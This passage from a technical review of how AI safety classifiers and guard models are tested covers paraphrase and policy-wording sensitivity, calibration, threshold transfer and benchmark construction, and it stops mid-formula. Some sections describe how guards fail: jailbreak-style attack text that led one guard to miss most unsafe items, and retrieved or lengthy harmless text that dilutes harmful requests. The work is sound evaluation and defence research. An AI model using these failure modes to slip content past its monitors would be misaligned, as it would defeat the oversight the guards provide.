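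A supporter of removal could reply that near the boundary, a small change in wording may also change people's judgments. Annotators should therefore rate the variants as well as the original. If 60% of them flag the original and 58% flag the variant, a change in the classifier's verdict is hard to justify, whereas a drop from 60% to 20% suggests that the edit altered the meaning. This comparison needs many annotators, because chance alone typically produces a difference of about 22 points between separate panels of ten and about 7 points between panels of 100.

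### Dual-use requests

The benchmark *OpenSafeIntent* concentrates on such borderline cases. Each of its 115 sets contains a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Of the paraphrase sets, 53.24% received only safe answers and about a fifth received only unsafe ones. If every answer had the same independent chance of being safe, that rate of all-safe sets would leave almost no all-unsafe sets. Whether an answer is safe therefore seems to depend mostly on the request and the model rather than the wording.

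The share of safe sets may be too high, because the automated grader was least reliable on dual-use requests. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, it scored answers to these requests an average of 0.71 points lower than human annotators did, compared with 0.08 points lower for both harmless and malicious requests. The grader still rated 58% of the answers that stayed general as unsafe, compared with 19% of those that turned the request into a safer task. If these ratings are right, an output guard cannot assume that an answer without step-by-step instructions is safe.

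The benchmark tests chat models, so classifiers would need a separate version. For input guards, it could use the harmless and malicious prompts as contrast pairs and count how often the verdict changes among the five dual-use wordings. It would also need repeat runs to measure how often the verdict changes on identical prompts, and enough human ratings of each wording to confirm that opinion stays the same. Output guards would need fixed answers with controlled rewordings, because a chat model's answers to five paraphrases differ in content as well as style. To measure accuracy on the dual-use prompts, the test would need at least two written policies, one that allows such requests and one that forbids them. It would then check whether the verdict changes with the policy and stays the same across the paraphrases.

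## Do policy wording, threshold and surrounding text change the verdict?

The same message can get a different verdict if a company rewords the classifier's instructions, moves the threshold or adds documents to the input. Young's prompt templates changed ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy by up to 21 points, and a stricter grading prompt made GPT-4o-mini far less sensitive to token refusals. A change in accuracy does not show whether the classifier became stricter or more lenient, so testers need to measure false alarms and misses separately.

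### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) turned seven public safety benchmarks into one yes-or-no task, in which a model either flags the content or doesn't. Each benchmark contributes 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful, and every model judges the same items. The items keep their original benchmark labels, so those labeled harmful range from jailbreaks to short descriptions of immoral acts.

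| Model | Accuracy | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Llama flagged almost everything, and OLMo let through more than half of the harmful items. Gemma and GPT-4.1 mini are only two points apart in accuracy, but Gemma flagged nearly five times as many harmless items and GPT-4.1 mini missed more than three times as many harmful ones.

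Which model is best also depends on how common harm is and how much each error costs. Hu combines these in one formula, where π is the harmful share of the content and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Hu's main comparison covers six open general-purpose models, with GPT-4.1 mini added only for reference. Among the six, OLMo has the lowest weighted error (misses and false alarms, weighted by how bad each is) when harm is rare. If 5% of content is harmful and both kinds of error count equally, the weighted error is 0.12 for OLMo, 0.18 for Qwen2.5 32B, the most accurate model in the study, and 0.07 for GPT-4.1 mini. A classifier that never flagged anything would have a weighted error of only 0.05. OLMo does better than that only if a miss counts more than four times as much as a false alarm, and at that point Qwen2.5 32B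 does better than OLMo.

Hu also ran four dedicated guards on six of the benchmarks, leaving out the one on everyday morality because such guards don't judge it.

| Guard | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Average of six general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% |

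All four guards had lower false-alarm rates than the general-purpose models' average, although that average would be about 23% without Llama 3.1 8B. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, so it was probably never meant to catch many of the harms it missed. WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps the benchmarks of the same names, which may inflate their results.

### Swapped letters and reworded policies

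In Hu's prompt, a general-purpose model answers (A) to flag an item and (B) to pass it. To test whether the results depend on the prompt, Hu swapped the two letters and, separately, reworded the policy. These are the results for OLMo 2 7B on the morality benchmark:

| Prompt | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 80% |
| Letters swapped | 73% | 2% |
| Policy reworded | 6% | 50% |

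OLMo mostly answered (B) both before and after the letters were swapped, so it went from missing most harmful items to flagging most harmless ones. Its accuracy stayed at roughly 60%.

Hu ran this test on four models and three benchmarks, twelve combinations in all. Swapping the letters reversed the main type of error in four of them. Gemma went from mainly false alarms to mainly misses in two, and OLMo did the opposite in two. Rewording the policy caused only one reversal, where OLMo went from slightly more misses to slightly more false alarms. But that count understates the effect of rewording, which also cut Llama 3.1 8B's false-alarm rate on XSTest from 97% to 49%. This doesn't count as a reversal because Llama still made more false alarms than misses.

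A single rewording may also change the policy's meaning. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, controlled for this when they tested models that judge whether an AI agent's recorded actions break a policy. A language model rewrote the policy, and the researchers treated a rewrite as equivalent only if three annotators agreed that it preserved the meaning in six respects, including scope and exceptions. They then subtracted the noise floor, measured as the share of pairs of identical runs that gave different verdicts.

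| Judge | Noise floor | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites (points) | Excess flips, exceptions moved to the front (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The most disruptive rewrite for Claude and DeepSeek only moved the policy's exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the start. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the test, showed no effect beyond noise. The Gemini figures exclude replies that the software could not read, and counting each of those as a flip would make Gemini's excess 26.6 points.

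Half of the items taken from the main dataset were ambiguous, compared with only about 10% of the dataset as a whole, so a typical sample might produce fewer flips. But the four smaller judges also had excess flips on clear cases alone. Weng and colleagues also added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes about a review committee. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. GPT-5.4 mini had the highest rate, though noise could account for more than half of it.

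### Calibration and temperature scaling

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own verdict, which is at least 0.5 when there are two options. The model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are right. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this. The tester sorts the N verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of verdicts n in it:

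expected calibration error = sum over bins of (n / N) × |share right − average confidence|

In this invented example, a model gives 200 verdicts at two levels of confidence.

| Verdicts | Confidence | Share right | Gap | Confidence after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 60% | 0.09 | 0.60 |

The expected calibration error is ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.09 = 0.12. The last column shows the effect of temperature scaling, which Pinneri and Louizos also tried. This method divides the log-odds by a number called the temperature. Here the temperature is 2, and dividing the log-odds by 2 takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or a confidence of 0.75. Scaling reduces both gaps to zero.

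At a threshold of 0.5, the model still gives the same 200 verdicts, and 65 of them are still wrong. Log-odds are positive for scores above 0.5 and negative for scores below it, and dividing them by a positive number changes neither their sign nor their order. But a company that flags only items above 0.80 would stop flagging those that had scored 0.90, unless it also lowered its threshold to 0.67, the scaled equivalent of 0.80.

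All six of Hu's general-purpose models were overconfident. Temperature scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, with the best temperatures ranging from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. But good calibration is a weak indicator of how well a model moderates. Llama's calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.12 after scaling, but the model still flagged 85% of the harmless items. OLMo's error of 0.13 was among the lowest even before scaling, although the model missed more than half of the harmful items.

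### Sending uncertain items to people

Confidence is more useful for deciding which items people should check. If a model's errors are concentrated among its least confident verdicts, reviewing those will remove more errors than reviewing a random sample of the same size. Hu measured the model's error rate on the items that remained after the least confident half went to people.

| Model | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the more confident half | Share of all errors sent to people |
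|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 64% |

The last column follows from the other two. A random half would contain 50% of the errors. Review helps OLMo and Llama less because they make many of their errors with high confidence. Temperature scaling can't improve these figures because it keeps the scores in the same order. It can only bring the scores closer to the actual chance of being correct, so that a rule such as "review everything below 0.7" selects verdicts with less than a 70% chance of being correct.

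Hu also asked the models to rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. For every model, these ratings were better calibrated than the probabilities but worse at picking out errors. A company that chose its confidence measure by calibration error alone would therefore choose the ratings and send fewer of the model's errors to its reviewers.

Reviewing half of all traffic is rarely practical. When people checked only the fifth of messages on which Gemma was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 12.6%. These figures also come from a balanced set, and if most traffic were harmless, reviewers would see mainly harmless messages.

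### Thresholds that do not carry over

To set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, a tester scores a sample of harmless items and picks the score that only 5% of them exceed. The same threshold can produce a higher or lower false-alarm rate on another set of harmless items, because the share that scores above it can differ.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds this way for several jailbreak detectors, using 200 harmless instructions from the curated dataset Dolly, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat. The false-alarm rate of one detector, MTK, ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model it monitored. Chance could account for a rate of up to about 9%, because the threshold was set on only 200 items. On WildChat, another set of real prompts, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5% for 19 of 20 combinations of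 detector and language model.

MTK's threshold was too low for real traffic because the curated instructions had lower scores than real users' prompts. Sample size was not the cause, since MTK raised fewer false alarms when the researchers set its threshold on an equally small sample from ToxicChat.

Other studies also show that a threshold chosen on one dataset can fail on another. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), thresholds carried between two datasets missed a 5% false-alarm target in 9 of 16 configurations for one vision-language model and 11 of 16 for another, with false-alarm rates as high as 79%. Resetting the threshold on harmless items from the new dataset met the study's criterion every time, but this requires knowing which new items are harmless. In Fomin's experiments, the best threshold ranged from 0.01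 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, and using 0.5 throughout lowered F1 by as much as 17 points on one dataset.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) describes a transfer failure and a separate measurement error, both concerning DonkeyRail. This public classifier is meant to catch hidden instructions that pass from one agent to the next. It flags an email agent's reply if the reply resembles the emails the agent has retrieved.

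For the transfer test, Xiao chose a threshold at which the classifier flagged none of 192 legitimate replies, then applied it to 192 legitimate replies to requests written from new templates, with source emails in new formats. The classifier flagged 15 of these (7.8%) when a model called GPT-6 Luna had written the replies and 69 (35.9%) when GPT-6.1 Sol had. In an earlier run, where the two sets shared templates, the threshold had produced no false alarms on the test set. The higher threshold also caught fewer real cases. With Luna, it caught 1 of the 19 replies that had passed on a working instruction, compared with 11 at the default threshold.

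The measurement error affected the classifier's published results. DonkeyRail's code estimated the false-alarm rate by linear interpolation between the nearest thresholds for which it had computed rates, instead of counting the harmless items that reached the threshold. Xiao found this in all 21 published configurations. Counting directly changed the false-alarm rate in 19 of them and only the catch rate in the other two.

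The largest known difference between published and counted rates is for a decision stump, a classifier that makes a single yes-or-no split and so produces only two scores. A threshold at or below the lower score flags everything, and one just above it flags only the items with the higher score, which were 1.5% of the harmless ones. The published rate was 50.0%, which no threshold would produce but which is roughly halfway along a line between 100% and 1.5%. For a classifier with three features and many possible scores, the difference was tiny (2.2% published, 1.9% counted). Testers should therefore apply the threshold to each item and count how many are flagged, especially when a classifier produces few distinct scores.

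### Harmless documents around a request

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document collection and adds the results to the user's question. If a guard reads the combined text, the documents may affect its verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and on two gpt-oss models with a guard prompt.

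The study took 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks and added to each five Wikipedia passages chosen by keyword search. As input guards, the guard models judged each question with and without the passages. As output guards, they judged each of 54,179 answers from eight language models twice, once with the plain question and once with the question and passages.

| | Lowest flip rate | Highest flip rate | Average flip rate | Flips from right to wrong |
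|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input guards | 3% | 24% | 10.9% | 72% |
| Output guards | 5% | 15% | 8.4% | 64% of a labelled sample of 150 |

Every question was harmful, so when an input guard's verdict flips from right to wrong, it is a new miss. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate as an input guard, and 90% of its flips were new misses, so the passages raised its miss rate by about 19 points. As an output guard, it was the most stable of the three Llama Guards, so a result for one role doesn't carry over to the other.

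She and colleagues also tested 1,569 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The input guards changed about 14% of their verdicts on these, but only a third of the changes were from right to wrong. The passages moved verdicts towards "safe" on both kinds of question, removing some false alarms and adding misses. Raising the threshold would have the same effects. The passages would therefore appear to reduce accuracy in a study that tested only harmful questions and to improve it in one that tested only harmless questions.

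The text's length does not seem to be the main cause, because for most guards one passage caused almost as many flips as ten. Its relevance is not the main cause either. Random passages, used as a control, lowered the input flip rate for three guards and raised it for the other two. The flip rates do not have a noise floor subtracted, so some of the smaller ones may be partly noise.

*LongGuard* (2026) tests the effect of length more systematically, placing test items at five positions in harmless Wikipedia text, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. As a control, it repeats a harmful item until the copies fill the same length. If a guard misses the item in Wikipedia text but catches the repeated copies, the harmless text has diluted the harmful part. If it misses both, the length itself is probably the problem. Dilution caused the averaging probe tested by Kramár and colleagues to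 fail.

Two remedies helped only a little. When She and colleagues told the guards to ignore retrieved documents, flip rates fell for all five output guards and three of the input guards. For four of the input guards, however, a larger share of the remaining flips went from a right verdict to a wrong one. More reasoning lowered gpt-oss-120b's flip rate by 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. A company could avoid the problem by sending the guard only the user's question, if its software keeps the question and documents apart, but the guard would then miss anything harmful in the documents.

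### When the verdict should change

A guard that ignored its policy would pass every test that only rewords the policy, so testers also need to change what the policy says and check that the verdict changes with it. CoPE's training data includes contradictory policies that require such changes in verdict.

Weng and colleagues gave five judges a strict policy and a lenient one that covered the same risks. The judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, and 515 of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe, as expected under a more lenient policy. Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning had a smaller effect. Gemini 3 Flash changed 35% of its verdicts when the policy became more lenient, but only 7.6%, after subtracting noise, under equivalent rewrites. The ratio was larger for every other judge. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that judges respond to real changes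 and meaningless rewrites "with comparable strength".

The Policy Invariance Score is less informative than the separate figures it summarizes, because it can penalize a judge heavily for very few flips. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and includes a penalty for the share of all flips that happen on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 0.46 points this way, although it flipped no more often than it did on identical input. A judge that flipped only one verdict in the whole test would score zero if that verdict was on a clear case.

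A change from strict to lenient wording can also be too easy, because a judge could respond to the tone of the policy without applying it to the case. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, ruled this out by crossing two rules with two cases. An invented example shows the design:

| | Company keeps records for 400 days | Company deletes records after 30 days |
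|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete records within 90 days | Violation | Complies |
| Rule: keep records for at least 90 days | Complies | Violation |

Each rule and each case appears once with each correct verdict, so a classifier that reads only the rule or only the case can do no better than chance. Sadhu and colleagues made 200 such sets from eight areas of regulation. Random guessing would get all four verdicts right in 6.25% of sets.

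Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard scored at chance because they never received the rule. LPG, a guard that Li and colleagues built to follow custom policies, did receive the rule but still got all four verdicts right in only 1% of sets. In another test, the rule that each case violated was replaced with one that allowed the same conduct. LPG changed its verdict in 7.1% of cases, although it correctly identified the position of the relevant rule more than 90% of the time.

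A general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters got none of the sets right when it had to answer in one word. When it could reason step by step first, it got about three quarters of a sample of 40 sets right. This suggests that some of the failures came from difficulty comparing numbers in a single step, not only from ignoring the rule. Removing the policy also changes guards' verdicts. When Li and colleagues withheld all of it, three models labelled nearly everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6%.

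*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ability on images. A medical education site's policy might allow a photograph with nudity that a children's site's policy would prohibit. The benchmark has 2,000 items made from 265 images and 28 policies, and 262 of the images are safe under some policies and unsafe under others. To produce the labels, three models voted on simple facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon, and software applied each policy's rules to those facts.

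The main measure, R, is the share of contrast pairs for which the classifier gets both verdicts right, averaged over groups of pairs. The two items in each pair share an image, but their policies require opposite verdicts.

| Model | F1 | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 19.6 | 1.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 59.2 | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6% |
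| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 76.9 | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner-VL has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but it almost never judged an image correctly under both policies. About half of the items are unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would get an F1 of about 66, and GuardReasoner-VL's F1 is therefore not evidence that it used the policy. Random guessing would get both verdicts right for 25% of images, and guards that score far below that mostly give an image the same verdict under both policies.

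Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on pairs of this kind, penalizing it whenever its "unsafe" score for an image was not clearly higher under the policy that forbids the image than under the policy that allows it. The 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 59.2 when trained without the penalty. It got both verdicts right almost as often on twelve policies unseen in training (70.4% of pairs) as on familiar ones (73.8%), whereas the 3-billion-parameter version fell from 79.0% on familiar policies to 50.5% on unseen ones. People who judged the items without seeing the labels were right 89% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would get both verdicts right in about 79% of pairs, not far above the larger version's scores.

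Reasoning helped here as well, raising the share of pairs that Qwen3.5 35B got right from 18.6% to 29.8%, but it also raised the average time per verdict from 0.12 to 13 seconds. PolicyShiftGuard 7B took 0.16 seconds and did better when Song and colleagues trained it to give only the verdict than when they trained it to reason first.

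## How are evaluation sets built and extended?

To measure any of these effects, testers need items with known correct verdicts. They write down a policy, choose seed items, decide how each change should affect the label, generate and check the variants, and freeze the set before running any classifier on it. Errors in these steps are easy to overlook because they look like classifier mistakes in the results.

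### The policy comes first

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test set for hate speech classifiers. They defined hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one, and listed the grounds for protection. To decide what to test, they read earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. From this they drew up 59 candidate tests and kept 29. They left out tests of humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

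Each of the 29 tests has a single correct label. Eighteen cover hateful text, such as threats or misspelled abuse, and eleven cover harmless text with similar wording. Several interviewees had complained that moderation systems flag people who quote a hateful remark to criticise it, so the researchers included a test for this. Google's Perspective classifier got only 15.6% of those cases right, although it correctly identified 89.5% of the hateful cases overall.

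Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *POLY-GUARD* from existing rules instead. (The set is unrelated to the guard model PolyGuard.) Their software collected more than 150 policies from platforms, regulators and professional bodies, and GPT-4o extracted over 1,000 rules from them. The set has more than 100,000 items in eight domains, including finance, law and education. A tester can trace each miss to a specific rule, which is impossible with a broad category such as "privacy". Kang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the policies are Western.

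They tested 19 guards on this set. Half of the items are unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would get an F1 of about 67. Only one guard beat that score on items based on the EU's AI Act, and none did on code generation. The guards' own policies may not cover these rules, or many of the labels may be wrong, and F1 scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

Kang and colleagues also conclude that small guards sometimes beat larger ones, partly because Llama Guard 3 1B had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion-parameter version (0.485 against 0.423). But the small model's recall was between 44% and 53% in every domain, and the published scores imply a precision of about 50%. Both are about what tossing a coin would give on a balanced set. By contrast, about 80% of the larger model's flags on social media were right.

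### Choosing harmful and harmless seeds

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* by writing 25 safe prompts of each of ten types, such as figures of speech, definitions and questions about fictional characters. They then made the smallest edit that turned a safe prompt into an unsafe one, for example changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The set has 250 safe prompts but only 200 unsafe ones because, in four of the types, one unsafe prompt serves as the contrast for two safe ones. The researchers also varied the vocabulary and sentence structure, for example never testing the same double meaning twice, because earlier work had suggested that similar test cases make results unstable.

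WildGuardTest, from Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, adds harmless prompts that look like attacks. GPT-4 wrote plain harmful prompts in 13 risk categories, along with harmless prompts that resemble them or touch on sensitive subjects. Software then rewrote both kinds with two to seven jailbreak tactics found in real conversations. By the published counts, the labelled prompts divide as follows:

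| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 413 | 490 |
| Rewritten as an attack | 341 | 455 |

A guard that treats elaborate framing as a sign of harm will raise many false alarms on the 455 harmless attacks. POLY-GUARD has no harmless attacks because its developers added attack text only to unsafe requests. That text caused Granite Guardian 5B to miss 92.8% of the unsafe items, while WildGuard missed only 19.8%. WildGuard may have recognised the harm, or it may have reacted to the attack text. Its training on harmless attacks makes the first explanation more likely, but testing it on harmless requests with the same attack text would have settled the question.

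Harmful and harmless seeds should also come from the same source. In *TRACE*, the unsafe prompts come from a safety benchmark and the safe ones from WildChat, so a guard can do well on prompts by telling the two collections apart. *TRACE* also tests guards on the reasoning that models produce before answering and on the answers. Fourteen of the 18 guards did best on prompts. *TRACE* concludes that reasoning is harder to judge, but part of the difference may come from the prompts' different sources. The same four models wrote all the reasoning and answers, so the source is much less of a clue there.

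### What should each change do to the label?

Testers should decide this before they generate any variants. If they wait until they have seen the verdicts, they may be tempted to call an awkward flip legitimate. For the invented gardening website, the list might look like this:

| Change to a question about hiding weight in a pumpkin | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Misspell two words | Still flag |
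| Put the unchanged question inside a request for a story | Still flag |
| Ask about growing a heavier pumpkin instead | Pass |
| Ask for a story about the cheat that leaves out the method | Pass |
| Add that the user is a judge who wants to catch cheats | Unclear until the policy says whether judges are exempt |

The last row needs a clearer policy, not more annotators.

The list of tests may need to change when a set is extended to new languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which adapts HateCheck to ten languages, drops the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. It also redesigns the misspelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, which don't use the Latin alphabet. It has 27 tests in most of the languages and 25 in Mandarin.

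### Label drift

Label drift occurs when an edit meant to preserve an item's correct label changes that label. For example, a language model asked to reword a harmful request may make it so vague or polite that it is no longer harmful. If the test set still labels the request as harmful, a classifier that correctly calls it safe is scored as having missed a harmful request.

A little drift can distort a low miss rate considerably. Let d be the share of harmful variants that have lost their harm, m the true miss rate on the rest, and f the share of drifted variants that the classifier flags anyway. Then

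measured miss rate = (1 − d) × m + d × (1 − f)

With d = 5%, m = 2% and f = 5%, the measured miss rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Drift also favours crude classifiers. A classifier that flags anything about pumpkins and contests would flag the drifted variants too, and the test would count these false alarms as catches.

Drift can also go the other way, when an edit meant to remove the harm leaves some behind. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, faced this problem when they built a set of 80,000 safe prompts that chat models might wrongly refuse. They proceeded as follows:

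1. A language model with few safety restrictions, Mixtral, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories.
2. Mixtral rewrote each one into five prompts that should be harmless but still sound alarming.
3. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe.
4. If they voted against a prompt, a less restricted model answered it, and the prompt still went into the set if the three judged the answer safe.

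In early attempts, Mixtral often just set the harmful request in a film or added words such as "legal", so the researchers instructed it to avoid both. The fourth step is risky because a weak model may give a harmless answer to a harmful question.

Against expert labels, the three-model vote let through 16% of the harmful prompts, while a human expert let through 8%. Cui and colleagues assume that at most 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful before the vote. If 100 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, 16 of them would pass the vote, along with 864 (96%) of the 900 safe prompts. Harmful prompts would then make up 16 of the remaining 880, or 1.8%.

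At a rate of 1.8%, about 1,450 of the 80,000 prompts are harmful ones that remain in the set. The researchers also selected a "hard" subset of about 1,000 prompts, each of which at least three leading models had refused. Models should refuse harmful prompts, so these are probably more common in the hard subset. If a tenth of the 1,450 had met the criterion, they would make up about 14% of the subset. Llama 3.1 70B refused only 3% of the hard prompts, which is some evidence against such a high share. Either few of the hard prompts are clearly harmful, or that model also answers harmful prompts.

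POLY-GUARD's safe items carry a similar risk. A language model made each one from an unsafe item, with instructions to edit as little as possible, keep the sensitive concept and switch to a purpose such as education or defence. If a policy bans usable instructions, a recipe is still unsafe when its stated purpose is educational, and the test would count a guard's correct flag as a false alarm.

### Four ways to preserve the label

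| Method | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic equivalence check | Can process thousands of variants | Accepts some that have changed and rejects many good ones |
| Back-translation | Needs no reader of the other language | Errors can cancel out, and the return trip adds new ones |
| Writing by hand | Can control meaning and produce natural wording | Slow, and depends on the writers' imagination |
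| Edits that leave the request identical | The request itself cannot drift | Tests added text, not rewording |

An automatic check usually uses a model to judge whether the original and the variant each follow from the other. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models (2026)* compares such a check with human judgement. People confirmed 94.7% of the variants the check accepted, but they also found many of the rejected ones valid. If the other 5.3% of accepted variants had all become harmless, the distortion would be slightly larger than in the example above. A strict check tends to keep variants that stay close to the original, so it may exclude the rewordings most likely to change a classifier's verdict.

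Back-translation means translating a text into another language and back. Testers can use the result as a paraphrase or compare it with the original to check the translation, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger did for Swahili and Amharic. A match is weak evidence that the translation is correct, because the software can mistranslate an ambiguous word and then reverse the mistake when translating back. A mismatch may also come from an error in the back-translation rather than in the translation being checked.

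Writing rewordings by hand suits changes that need judgement, such as Bassani and Sanchez's indirect prompts. To place a request in a story or other frame, testers can keep its wording identical and add text around it. They still have to check that the added text contains no claim that matters under the policy, such as that the user is a judge.

### Who checks the labels?

Röttger and colleagues had five trained annotators label each of HateCheck's 3,901 draft cases. For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. They removed these 22 and every other case built from the same sentence templates, 173 in all, so that no protected group would have fewer cases than the others. This left 3,728 cases in the final set.

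Reviewers should not know which verdict the tester hopes for. For example, in *EST-PRM (2026)*, which tests models that grade mathematical reasoning, three experts checked 500 edited solutions without knowing the kind of edit or the grading model's score. For one kind of edit, they found that 3.6% of the solutions no longer had valid reasoning, although 99.2% kept the same final answer.

Checking a small sample of labels can miss an error rate that matters. For *Guardian-as-an-Advisor (2026)*, two people reviewed the labels on 128 items from a dataset for guard models. One agreed with every label, and the other disagreed with one. Even with no errors in 128 items, the whole set could have an error rate of about 2.3%, which is as high as some guards' miss rates.

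The way testers choose which items to recheck also affects the labels. For WildGuardTest, three annotators labelled each item, with only moderate agreement on whether prompts were harmful (a kappa of 0.55). Rao and colleagues took the majority label, ran GPT-4 on the set, and inspected the items where its label differed. GPT-4 was also one of the models they compared on the set. With two possible labels, any correction could only change a label to match GPT-4's, and items that both GPT-4 and the annotators mislabelled went unnoticed. Rao and colleagues could have avoided this by also inspecting a random sample.

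Some newer sets rely mainly on models. *SingGuard-NSFA (2026)* describes a benchmark for agent guards in which seven models vote on each item. An item needs four votes for "risky" or four for "benign", and the developers discard the rest as ambiguous. With seven votes and two options, one side always gets at least four, so the rule can discard an item only if some model gives neither answer. An item that splits the models four to three stays in the set with a firm label. Publishing the vote counts would let testers set aside these closely split items.

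| Set | Size | Source of the labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 3,728 cases | Its authors, checked by five people per case | Disputed cases, and text that needs context |
| XSTest | 450 prompts | The researchers who wrote them | Long prompts, conversations, other languages |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 prompts with answers | Majority of three people | Prompts written by real users |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones | Vote of three models | A matched harmful prompt for each safe one |
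| POLY-GUARD | Over 100,000 items | Set when a model generated the item | Harmless requests with attack text |
| TRACE | 1,993 prompts, 5,000 answers with reasoning | Vote of three models, with people for unresolved cases | Safe and unsafe prompts from one source |
| SingGuard-NSFA | 63,431 requests and 29,972 answers | Vote of seven models | A separate category for narrow votes |

### Why 2,000 variants are not 2,000 independent items

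Variants of the same request are not independent, so each extra variant adds less information than a new request would. The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would give the same margin of error.

Suppose there are n seeds with k variants each. Each variant scores 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. Let v be the variance of one score and ρ the correlation between the scores of two variants of the same seed, and assume scores from different seeds are independent.

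The sum of the k scores for one seed has k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the seed's average:

v × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

The average over n seeds has a variance n times smaller:

v × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / (nk)

With N independent items the variance would be v / N. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

N = nk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

For 200 seeds with ten variants each and a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same seed, the effective sample size is 2,000 / 5.5, or about 364. If the true miss rate is 10%, the margin of error is about 3.1 points, compared with 1.3 points for 2,000 independent items.

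| Variants for each of 200 seeds | Total items | Effective size, ρ = 0.1 | Effective size, ρ = 0.5 | Effective size, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 364 | 267 | 211 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 714 | 333 | 217 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1,053 | 364 | 220 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 1,379 | 381 | 221 |
| Unlimited | | 2,000 | 400 | 222 |

The last row is n / ρ, the limit on effective size however many variants are added. At a correlation of 0.5, going from ten variants per seed to twenty adds 2,000 items but raises the effective size by only about 17. Using the original 2,000 items for 400 seeds with five variants each would raise the effective size from 364 to 667.

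Testers can estimate the correlation ρ from a pilot. If p is the error rate and q is the share of same-seed pairs in which the classifier gets both variants wrong, then ρ = (q − p²) / [p(1 − p)]. For example, if p is 10% and q is 5.5%, ρ is 0.5.

The best number of variants also depends on cost. Let A be the cost of writing a new seed and B the cost of making and checking each variant. For a fixed budget, the margin of error is smallest when

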